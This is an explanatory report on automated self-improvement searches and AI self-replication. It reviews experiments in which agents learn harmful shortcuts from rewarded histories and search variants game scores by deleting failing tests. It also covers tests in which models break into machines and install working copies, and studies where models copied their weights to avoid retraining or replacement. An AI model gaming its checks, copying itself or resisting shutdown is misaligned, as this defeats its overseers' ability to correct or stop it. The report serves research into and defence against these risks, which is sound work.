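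The clearest case of learning the wrong lesson was a simulated customer-service agent. It ran for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested its safety every ten. The tests found nothing wrong through round 50, but at round 60 its safety collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. From this it derived the rule that refunds lead to good ratings, and it began to follow that rule.

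Shao and colleagues tested seven leading models for the same weakness, using 40 invented cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case came with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent that had learned to reassure people told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models took the harmful shortcut in 71.8 per cent of cases. Without the history, they never did. An instruction to treat the memories only as references reduced the figure to 51.4 per cent. Because the researchers wrote the histories, these figures show how easily a misleading record can steer an agent but give little evidence of how often real work produces such a record.

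Tools also caused problems. Each of 25 tests gave an agent a harmless reason to build a tool, then a riskier task in which it could reuse the tool. A tool that unpacks archive files, for example, might later receive a file designed to overwrite something outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. Much of this is ordinary insecure programming, but saving the tool carries the mistake into later work.

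The agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.28 per cent of them. When the prompt told it to check for safety first, it refused 69.0 per cent, so part of the problem was that it hadn't been checking. Even with that prompt, almost a third of the malicious projects got through.

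Changes to weights had a more gradual effect. In one method, a model invents coding problems and trains itself on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues checked models trained this way every ten steps and found that they became less safe as training went on, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training then raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before the self-training.

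*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) examines what happens when agents are repeatedly rewarded for breaking rules. Its first set of experiments follows a single agent that earns high rewards by departing from its training. The second follows a group of agents, in which a successful violation can spread by imitation. Both open and closed models started out well behaved but moved quickly towards unaligned behaviour. Current reinforcement learning methods for alignment gave only limited protection.

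These experiments deliberately reward misconduct, so they are best read as evidence about what agents do under that condition. A coding agent would have a similar incentive if skipping tests let it deliver repairs sooner and customers rated faster repairs more highly. If agents also shared their notes, one agent's shortcut could become common practice without any engineer choosing it.

There is less evidence that harm builds up from one change to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out that showing this requires measurements at intermediate stages, because comparing the first and last versions can't reveal how the harm arose. Shao and colleagues took such measurements and found a steady decline in one setting and a sudden break in the other, so a company could not rely on a single schedule of safety tests for both.

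### Why a bigger search finds more cheats

Misleading ratings and removable markers are both faults in a score, and a larger search is more likely to find such faults. Suppose the company searches for a better version of its coding agent by testing variants on 100 known bugs. A bug counts as fixed if the software passes its tests. The scoring program doesn't check for deleted tests, so a variant can pass by deleting the ones that fail. Suppose one variant in 100 does this and gets full marks, while none of the others fixes every bug.

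Among N variants, the chance that the winner is a cheat is

1 − 0.99ᴺ.

With 10 variants, the chance that at least one cheats is about 10 per cent. It rises to 63 per cent with 100 variants, 87 per cent with 200, and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. The chance rises because the search tries more variants, even though each one is no more likely to cheat than before. When a variant does cheat, it ranks first by score.

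The fault can have this effect even if it doesn't give full marks. Suppose honest variants average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and the same rare trick adds only 10 points. If the scores follow bell curves, about 7 per cent of the variants that score 60 use the trick, rising to 36 per cent at 65 points and 80 per cent at 70. The best of 200 honest variants would score about 64 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 69. A bigger search therefore pushes the winning score into the range where the trick is common.

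The benefit of searching can grow much more slowly than this risk. In the model of *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but the gain grows at best roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants. Going from 10 variants to 1,000 would then roughly triple the gain, while in the example of the deleted tests it would raise the chance that the winning variant cheats from 10 per cent to near certainty.

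A score can also mislead without any cheating. Chen and colleagues work out what happens when a search tries N changes that do nothing at all, measures each with some random error, and accepts any change that beats the current best. The expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

On average, 99 useless changes produce 4.2 apparent improvements. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the reported gain averages about 12.5 points. Real searches reuse the same test tasks, which makes their errors less independent, so these figures are a baseline for comparison and not a prediction.

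Testing the winner on new tasks exposes luck, because a lucky score is unlikely to repeat, but it may not expose cheating. If the new tasks use the same scoring program, a variant that deletes failing tests will do well on them too. Chen and colleagues describe a model trained against its own judgement. The share of answers its judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at 20 per cent. Judges built on other companies' models accepted many of the same errors. In another experiment, a robot was supposed to reach a target, but the test counted it as arriving when it touched an invisible sphere around the target. The robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Over 123 rounds, its changes kept passing the tests, but it never completed the real task.

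The best protection is a second test that works differently from the first and isn't used in the search. For the coding agent, an engineer could restore the deleted tests or spend a morning reading the winning variant's repairs. Reading the repairs of all 200 variants would not be feasible.

### How strong are the claims of recursive self-improvement?

Many researchers now present such searches as early forms of recursive self-improvement. In an audit completed in October 2026, Chen and colleagues collected papers that use the phrase or a close variant in their title or abstract. Of these, 114 had a working improvement loop and an experiment, and 90 of those 114 described their own system as recursively self-improving.

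Most of the 90 studies offered some evidence that the final system was better, but only 60 per cent tested it on tasks that hadn't been used to choose the changes. Only 37 per cent compared it with a method that used an equal budget. Only 22 per cent ran the whole search at least twice and tested the results properly, so most of the studies can't show whether another run would succeed.

Gains from a search vary in how well they carry over to new tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another search for better coding agents, raised accuracy by about 42 points, from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, on the tasks used in the search. The same agent also improved on two sets of new tasks, but only by 10.0 and 13.3 points.

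A better agent also isn't necessarily better at making improvements, which is what the claim of recursion is about. Suppose the coding agent's second version raised its score by 1 point in one round, and its ninth version raised it by 8. The ninth may be better at finding improvements, or improvements may have been easy to find at that stage. To separate these explanations, researchers have to give both versions the same starting agent to improve and the same budget, and compare the results. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test.

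Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only 4 ran a swap test with equal budgets. Swap tests have given mixed results. In MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In AIDE², an improver found by the search finished at 0.780 and one designed by people at 0.782, a result its researchers called inconclusive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison between changing and unchanging improvers shows that letting the improver change helped over a whole run, but it doesn't show that a later agent would beat an earlier one from the same starting point.

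An AI assistant did much of the first reading for the audit, and humans checked only part of its work. A human independently read a random sample, and a third reader who settled the disagreements sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. In that sample, 45 per cent of self-described recursive studies used properly separate tasks, and 14 per cent had repeated and tested runs. The published figures for the whole group are therefore probably too high. The audit also counts only what papers report, so a missing test doesn't mean that a system would have failed it.

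On this evidence, automated searches can produce better agents, especially for tasks whose answers a computer can check. The claim that these agents also become better at improving agents has some support, but very few studies have tested it well.

### What takes a system out of this class

A search can be impressive and still remain under human control, since none of the audit's measures concerns who may release the result. The classification depends on whether the limits that people set still hold.

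People lose control over deployment when a system releases changes automatically without terms they have approved, as in the earlier case of the search that promoted its own winner. Blanket permission to release the top scorer is riskier when the score is faulty, because the top scorer in a large search is the variant most likely to have benefited from a mistake in the test. An agent that rewrites itself during use deploys each change as it makes it, so people need to approve the terms before it starts, and someone must be able to restore an earlier version.

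A system also leaves the class if it grants itself resources. Selection can favour this without anyone intending it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved partly by making several attempts at each task, and the stronger ones generally cost more to run than the first agent. If the score ignores cost, a variant that finds a way to start extra instances on idle servers may be selected because of it. Those instances are uncontrolled replication, because nobody authorised them. A spending cap that the variants cannot edit prevents this better than a penalty in the score, because they can learn to get around the penalty.

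When a system can alter its evaluator, the effect depends on what the evaluator decides. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators under rules that people wrote, so it remains a controlled search. The agent that removed the markers broke a rule, but it was in a sandbox, and its false score gave it no access to anything outside. If a person has to approve each winner using an independent test, a corrupted evaluator wastes the search's budget and may mislead that person, but they can still reject the winner. If a passing score is enough to permit a system to run, a system that can change the score can authorise itself. The tests and logs behind the score have to be kept where the candidates cannot change them, as do the permission checks that Lin and colleagues discuss.

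## How close are AI systems to replicating without control?

By November 2026, researchers had shown in several tests that AI models can set up working copies of a model on other computers. In the tests that measured this most directly, people had told the models to do it. There is no publicly documented case of an AI system spreading this way outside a test.

News reports about these experiments often fail to distinguish between whether a system can replicate if it tries (capability), whether it tries when nobody has asked it to (propensity), and whether it has replicated outside experiments (occurrence). A system with high capability and no propensity would still be dangerous, because a person could tell it to replicate.

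To replicate without permission, the coding agent would have to complete four steps: gain access to another computer with enough memory and processing power, obtain the weights, start a working copy, and keep that copy running despite restarts, unpaid bills and intervention by an administrator. Failure at any step would stop it. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works only 41 per cent of the time, so high scores on separate steps can exaggerate how close a system is to being able to replicate.

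### The first claims, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an interviewer that models might be able to "replicate and survive in the wild" at some point from 2025 to 2028, according to Futurism's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*. That December, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two fairly modest models could already replicate: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with about 70 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, with about 72 billion.

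The researchers gave each agent a Linux command line and told it to replicate itself. Each agent had to identify its own files, copy them, and start a second instance on the same computer or another one on the network. Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!* gives success rates of 50 per cent for the Llama agent and 90 per cent for the Qwen agent. In some trials, an agent decided that a restart would fix a technical fault and switched itself off.

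These agents copied their own weights, but they ran on local hardware and already had all the access they needed, so they had no defences to overcome. The experiment mainly tested the third step, starting a working copy. Pan and colleagues also reported that agents could use replication to avoid shutdown and to make chains of copies, and they warned that AI systems might eventually form a species and collude against humans. The experiment is very weak evidence for that warning, because the agents were copying files on a machine that its owners had opened to them.

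In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). More capable models generally did better. The group contrasted this with the results of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models and judged the risk minimal. Pan and colleagues say they followed the same evaluation protocol, but Živě.cz notes that in their 2024 work they added a little to the agent's starting strategy. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the harness rather than the models.

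### RepliBench: the steps one at a time

In RepliBench (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divided the ability to replicate into 20 families of tasks. These cover four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, deploying a model on new computers, and persisting there. The models were following AISI's instructions, and the tasks were separate, so no model had to complete the whole sequence for a single copy.

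AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for seven models. The best scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest version of each. The measure was "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if at least one attempt in ten succeeds. That is a generous standard. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

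pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

and p needs to be only about 6.7 per cent for this to reach 50 per cent. A system that can retry quietly might manage with such odds, but one that gets a single chance before somebody notices would usually fail.

Models did well wherever a task had a clear interface. They could navigate computing providers' websites, rent a machine of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers, so AISI expected them to need human help to open ordinary accounts. That is an obstacle for a system that replicates by renting machines, but much less of one for a system that breaks into them.

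*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. This rate does not measure the chance that a model released onto the internet would establish itself there.

### Palisade Research: breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested the steps together. They prompted each agent to break into a named computer and install a working copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

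The test conditions were easy. The agents could run any command without approval. Each target had one deliberate weakness that was simple to exploit, and none had the firewalls, rate limits or intrusion detection that a company would normally use. The targets also stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them, and had graphics processors (GPUs) powerful enough to run the model.

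Open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights and harness. Claude and GPT models could not do this because their weights are on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model that did the work | Model it installed | Refused | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 1 of 26 | 0% | 0% |
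| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 0 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |

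Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their rates, which is reasonable for a study of capability. The last column, calculated from their counts, is closer to what a person would get by simply asking. But refusals were erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 per cent of the time on the first target, never on the second, and 78 per cent on the third.

The most widely quoted result, Opus 4.6's 81 per cent, is the rate at which Claude replicated Qwen, not itself. Results for different companies' models are also only loosely comparable, because the Qwen agents handed the copying to a helper, while Claude and GPT did everything in one session. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both scored 33 per cent, but GPT-5.4's figure comes from only 36 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent.

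Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a responding copy in only 2. Opus 4.5 also gained full control in every run, transferred the weights in 32 of 37, and produced 6 responding copies. The rise in the overall success rate from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months therefore came almost entirely from moving large files and configuring software correctly. Developers want their agents to have these ordinary engineering skills, so this part of the capability is hard to hold back.

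### A chain across four computers

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make copies. They saved successful Qwen3.5-122B copies and set them against new targets. Leaving out refusals, these second-generation attempts succeeded 9 per cent of the time, and third-generation attempts 6 per cent. With one attempt at each stage, the chance of getting through all three would be

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

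or about one in a thousand. The restarts from saved copies hide how quickly such a line would usually die out.

The smaller Qwen3.6-27B nevertheless completed an unbroken chain of three copies. The researchers rented four machines from different providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the agent on the first machine one prompt. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the prompt and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, an average of about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers had arranged in advance for each machine to find the next one under the same name, and they stopped the experiment after the third copy. One completed chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work.

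*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a computer worm, malicious software designed to copy itself from machine to machine, that used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security weaknesses. On average it spread to 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network, and in the best run it reached seven generations. Many of the machines were too weak to run the model, so the copies there relied on copies elsewhere in the network.

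The researchers built in limits on the worm's spread and gave it no means of hiding. They built the system to spread and don't claim that the model wanted to. Still, a week of continuous spreading is better evidence of persistence than a copy that answers one request. It also suggests that a specialised harness can make up for much of what a small model lacks.

### Replication without a data centre

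All these copies needed at least some machines with a powerful GPU, and such machines are fairly scarce. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether models could replicate on cheap household devices instead. They concluded that small models may be only months away from doing so.

The researchers tested the parts separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. In one test, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers spread Gemma4-26B across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-token reply would take nearly 13 minutes.

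The replication test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers started an agent on one and had it spread to the others, which accepted its commands without a password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. But it installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a ninetieth of its size, while GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server. No other open-weight model in the test finished without direction from GLM-5.2.

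Nobody has shown a small model copying itself across household devices. The models capable of this are too big to run on such devices, and smaller ones can't do it reliably. Zhou and Freeman project that a model of about 30 billion weights will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, with small replicators possible soon after. They base this projection on the past rate of improvement on a general index of AI capability.

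A difference in tasks probably explains why this appears to conflict with Palisade's results, in which Qwen3.6-27B, a model with fewer than 30 billion weights, had already crossed four machines in May. Palisade's machines had data-centre GPUs, which routinely run models of that size, and its harness divided the work in a way that suited small models. Success seems to depend on the target and the harness about as much as on general capability, which is also a reason to doubt the precise date in Anthropic's projection.

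Even a capable small model would replicate slowly on the TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that, at the boxes' speed, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up one new copy, and Gemma4-26B 71 to 150 hours. They also estimate that a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B at 15 devices per copy. The combined output of those copies would equal that of only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

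Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years even at the fastest rate, but that is the total work, which a growing number of copies would share. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. At four days each, these would take about ten weeks, provided that nobody removed any copies and they kept finding suitable devices.

The last condition is the important one. Suppose a population doubles every T days when nobody interferes, and each copy lasts L days on average before someone removes it. If both rates stay constant, the population grows only when

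L > T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 T.

If the number of copies doubled every four days, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about six days to stop the spread. If it doubled every hour, a rate Palisade's copies might approach if targets were plentiful, they would have less than an hour and a half. A slow replicator gives people time to respond, but only if someone is looking for it, and owners of cheap TV boxes usually aren't.

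The experiments differ a good deal in which of the four steps they covered.

| Study | Obtaining resources | Obtaining the weights | Starting a working copy | Keeping it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Supplied | Supplied | Tested | Some tests of avoiding shutdown |
| RepliBench | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately |
| Air and colleagues | Tested on weak targets | Supplied or public | Tested | Not tested beyond a working reply |
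| Guan and colleagues | Tested on a seeded network | Supplied | Tested | Seven days, without hiding |
| Zhou and Freeman | Tested on open devices | Public model | Tested, with a smaller model | Not tested |

Except in RepliBench's separate tasks, no agent in these experiments had to obtain guarded weights. This step is hardly needed for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded them instead of copying them from the first machine. For Claude or GPT, obtaining the weights is a large obstacle, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether such a model could overcome it.

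An AI agent may be able to replicate without copying its model's weights. *Personality self replicators* points out that agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw are defined by text files of around 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy only its instructions and memory. Palisade's largest Qwen model, by comparison, takes up 119 gigabytes, over two million times as much. This kind of replication is therefore easier to start than one that copies the weights. It is also easier to stop if the copies rely on a commercial model, because the provider can cut off their access.

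### Soft targets and conspicuous copies

Security experts have mostly accepted these results but questioned their implications. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, said Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He expected the results to look much less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI systems acting on their own.

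Anthropic's study drew a similar response. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found it technically interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Bonifacic also considered the threat less novel than it seems in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more troubled because he thought a worm that could improvise without relying on a central service might be hard to contain.

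The other main objection is that copying model weights is easy to notice. A conventional worm is tiny and can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, but 119 gigabytes of weights take more than two and a half hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second. Tom's Hardware also expects the traffic from a model split across many household devices to be very easy to detect.

Air and colleagues concede most of this. They list the missing defences and think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main bottleneck in the real world. But they reply that detection, though possible, may come too late, because large transfers and new model servers are normal in places that already run AI, each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. They also note that success rates are rising fast.

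The comparison with 10 days is somewhat unfair, since that median covers all kinds of intrusion, many of them far quieter than copying a huge file and then running a GPU at full load. The argument from the trend is stronger. Poorly defended machines also exist outside laboratories, such as Kimwolf's two million devices. At present, though, the machines that are easiest to break into tend to be bad at running models. Machines that run them well are fewer, and someone usually monitors their costs. The experts are right about current systems, but their objection would be much weaker if capable models became small enough to run on poorly defended machines.

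### Can language models evolve by copying themselves?

The copies in Palisade's chain had the same weights and prompt as the original, so selection had almost no variation to act on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) tested what it would take for language models to evolve.

To introduce variation, Hintze had the models reproduce through a text, which he calls a genome. A program outside the model runs this text, which trains a new model on the text itself. The new model then writes the text out for the next generation, and any mistakes it makes are the mutations. Like the tape in von Neumann's design, the text is both run as instructions and copied.

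The first such model had about 1.2 million weights and was trained only to repeat this cycle. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of its 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation was fatal, since almost any random change to a computer program breaks it. When Hintze added comments, which don't affect how the program runs, a changed word in one of them passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, so the variation was heritable.

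To see whether selection could improve a model, he started with a poor copier and gave each of 100 models an equal computing budget B. A model that used C of it for its own training could have

k = ⌊(B − C) / R⌋

offspring, rounded down, where R is the cost of each. With a budget of 40 units and a cost of 1 unit per offspring, the ancestor used 15.6 units and had 24 offspring, but only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations the average was 92 per cent. Two mutations accounted for the change. A model with both used 14.5 units and had 25 offspring, so it gained almost nothing in numbers and a great deal in how many of them worked.

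In an earlier run, Hintze rewarded only fast copying. A mutant that barely trained its model took over the population in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, so the whole population was extinct by generation 18.

Hintze tried using Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, to train a child model on the parent's output. This took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and the child acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. He concludes that large models can't yet reproduce this way with a reasonable amount of data and computing time. He also notes that selection favours accurate copying, and that a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero, which may stop its evolution.

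Hintze's models ran in a sandbox with no network access and a budget he set, so people could end the experiment at any time. His results make the evolution of escaped weights seem unlikely. They give less reason to doubt that agents could evolve by passing on notes and instructions, which can vary without retraining. A worm like the one Guan and colleagues built can adapt without evolving, because its model can work out a new approach for each machine.

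### Would they try, and has it happened?

In most of the capability studies, researchers told the agent to replicate, so the success rates don't show how likely agents are to try it on their own. Other experiments have looked for attempts that nobody requested, and whether agents make them depends heavily on the situation.

Air and colleagues summarise three studies in which models tried to copy themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave models control of a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models attempted to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When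 given an opportunity to copy its weights out, the model did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

The control result is as important as the others, because the model almost never tried to replicate without the special documents. AISI likewise reports no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured capability rose. Current models seem not to copy themselves by default, but some will when the situation gives them a reason. The first experiment is the most relevant to companies, since agents are commonly under pressure to keep a service running. An agent may be authorised to start more instances on a cluster it already controls, so a count of attempts overstates the amount of uncontrolled replication.

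Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's results don't mean an AI system has already spread across the internet by itself, and that the scenarios are risks under study, not attacks known to have happened. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told reporters that nobody yet knows how likely such an event is. She said the chance was not zero, but that the event was not certain.

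The closest real events to uncontrolled replication are incidents in which agents exceeded their authorised scope during tests. Anthropic has disclosed four such incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. After finding the fourth, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Unauthorised access is part of the first step in replication, but it does not by itself create a running copy of the system.

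The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence against a large population of escaped models, which would produce heavy traffic and use a lot of computing power. It is much weaker evidence against a few copies on neglected servers. Anthropic can search its own records for signs of trouble, but no developer has transcripts from an open-weight model running on someone else's private machine.

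## Why is uncontrolled replication treated as unacceptable?

Writers who disagree about how soon AI systems could spread by themselves still agree that people shouldn't let it happen, although a few escaped copies on neglected servers might do no harm for years. Müller and colleagues, replying to Boudry, note that he accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat and disputes only how close it is. Five arguments support preventing uncontrolled replication. They rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

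### Shutdown must reach every copy

People can stop a single agent with one command, but once it has copied itself to machines that nobody has listed, they have to stop every copy, because any survivor can start the spread again. This argument holds only if each copy can run without the others, people don't know where all the copies are, and a surviving copy can still replicate. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the copies met the first condition because they needed nothing from the original machine after the transfer.

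Suppose defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping each copy, independently of the rest. With 20 copies, they have an 82 per cent chance of stopping them all. With 1,000 copies, they miss ten on average and have about a one in 23,000 chance of stopping them all.

The kind of machine a system runs on also affects how hard it is to shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown fairly straightforward while a system is confined to data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Finding the hardware that a rogue system runs on may be effectively impossible. Anthropic's study of household devices reached a similar view. Its advice, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, is to make such spread difficult but also to prepare for a world in which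 replicators are "here to stay".

Courts could face the same difficulty. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a legal argument about companies run entirely by algorithms. In some places, a person or program can register a company within an hour for as little as $70. If copies of an algorithm-run company exist in three jurisdictions, a court can dissolve one and another court can seize the assets of the second without affecting the third.

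A system that resists removal would be even harder to stop. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that it might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and restart when people relax containment. He therefore separates containment, which halts the spread, from "threat neutralization", which people must finish before lifting containment.

His containment measures range from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. He also cites a RAND analysis by Vermeer whose global options include an internet shutdown and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which can disable electronics over a wide area. These measures could themselves do enormous damage, so no government would use them against a nuisance. A replicator that did only moderate harm might therefore survive because removing it completely would do more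 harm than tolerating it.

### Numbers can grow

The number of copies need not stay small. Suppose each copy makes three new copies and then stops, and defenders remove 60 per cent of the new ones before they can replicate. Each copy then leaves

3 × (1 − 0.60) = 1.2

copies in the next generation. After 20 generations, the population is 1.2²⁰, or about 38 times its original size. If defenders remove 70 per cent instead, each copy leaves 0.9, and after 20 generations the population has shrunk to 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent of its original size. A thousand copies become about 38,000 in one case and about 120 in the other.

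Defenders would have to remove more than two thirds of the copies to shrink the population, or more than 90 per cent if each copy made ten new ones. Twenty generations would take 18 hours at the average pace of Palisade's four-machine chain. At four days per copy, a pace closer to the estimates for TV boxes, they would take 80 days.

These averages don't show how much depends on luck. If each new copy has an independent 40 per cent chance of surviving, a lineage that starts from a single escaped copy has a 56 per cent chance of dying out, even though the average number of copies is growing. But if ten copies escaped separately, the chance that all ten lineages died out would be only about 0.3 per cent.

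The argument holds only if copies can replicate repeatedly, suitable machines are available and the removal rate stays below the threshold. Growth would slow as vulnerable machines ran out. Still, the example shows that removing more than half of the copies in every generation may not be enough to stop growth.

Large numbers of copies also make harm harder to predict. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an early METR paper, argues that once a system can spread many copies outside human control, people have to consider what thousands or millions of them might accomplish over years of running. Even fairly simple harmful activities could then do significant damage. A fraud that works once in 10,000 attempts is of little use to one agent that makes ten attempts a day, but 38,000 such agents would succeed about 38 times a day.

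### Imperfect removal favours variants that escape it

In the growth example, all copies were alike. Now suppose there are 10,000 copies, and defenders remove 70 per cent of each new generation, which is enough to make the population shrink. One per cent of the copies are harder to detect and pass this trait on. Defenders remove only 40 per cent of their offspring, so each variant leaves 1.8 copies on average, while each ordinary copy leaves 0.9.

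| Generation | Ordinary copies | Harder to detect | Total | Share harder to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 4 | 6,495 | 1,050 | 7,545 | 14% |
| 7 | 4,735 | 6,122 | 10,857 | 56% |
| 10 | 3,452 | 35,705 | 39,157 | 91% |

The total number of copies falls by about a quarter over the first four generations, so defenders who counted only the total would think their efforts were working. By the tenth generation, the population is nearly four times its original size, and variants that started at 1 per cent make up about 91 per cent of it, without any copy needing to plan this or want to survive.

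The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this process to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. It claims that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow escape. This is true when removal is the main reason copies fail, which is the situation defenders would be trying to create. But if most copies fail because they can't find a powerful enough machine, selection will mainly favour copies that run on weaker ones.

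The argument also depends on copies inheriting differences, such as those in their notes and instructions. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports a test in which instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by their predecessors. By the fifth generation, their success rate had risen from 45 to 84 per cent. This is good evidence that copies can inherit improvements, though it doesn't show that they would become better at avoiding removal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that selection will favour several traits at once, including the ability to evade detection, earn money efficiently and resist interference.

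Defenders can weaken this effect by acting while the population is small. If one copy in 100 carries the useful difference, there is an 82 per cent chance that no copy in a group of 20 carries it. Defenders can also combine several unrelated methods of removal, since a variant that escapes one may not escape another. Weak removal over a long period is the worst approach because it gives resistant variants time to spread.

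### Copies compete with people for resources

AI systems and people use many of the same resources, including processors, electricity and network capacity. The HUN-REN Centre argues that an efficient self-replicating system will therefore eventually divert resources that people need to survive. It adds that such a system needn't be more intelligent than people, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

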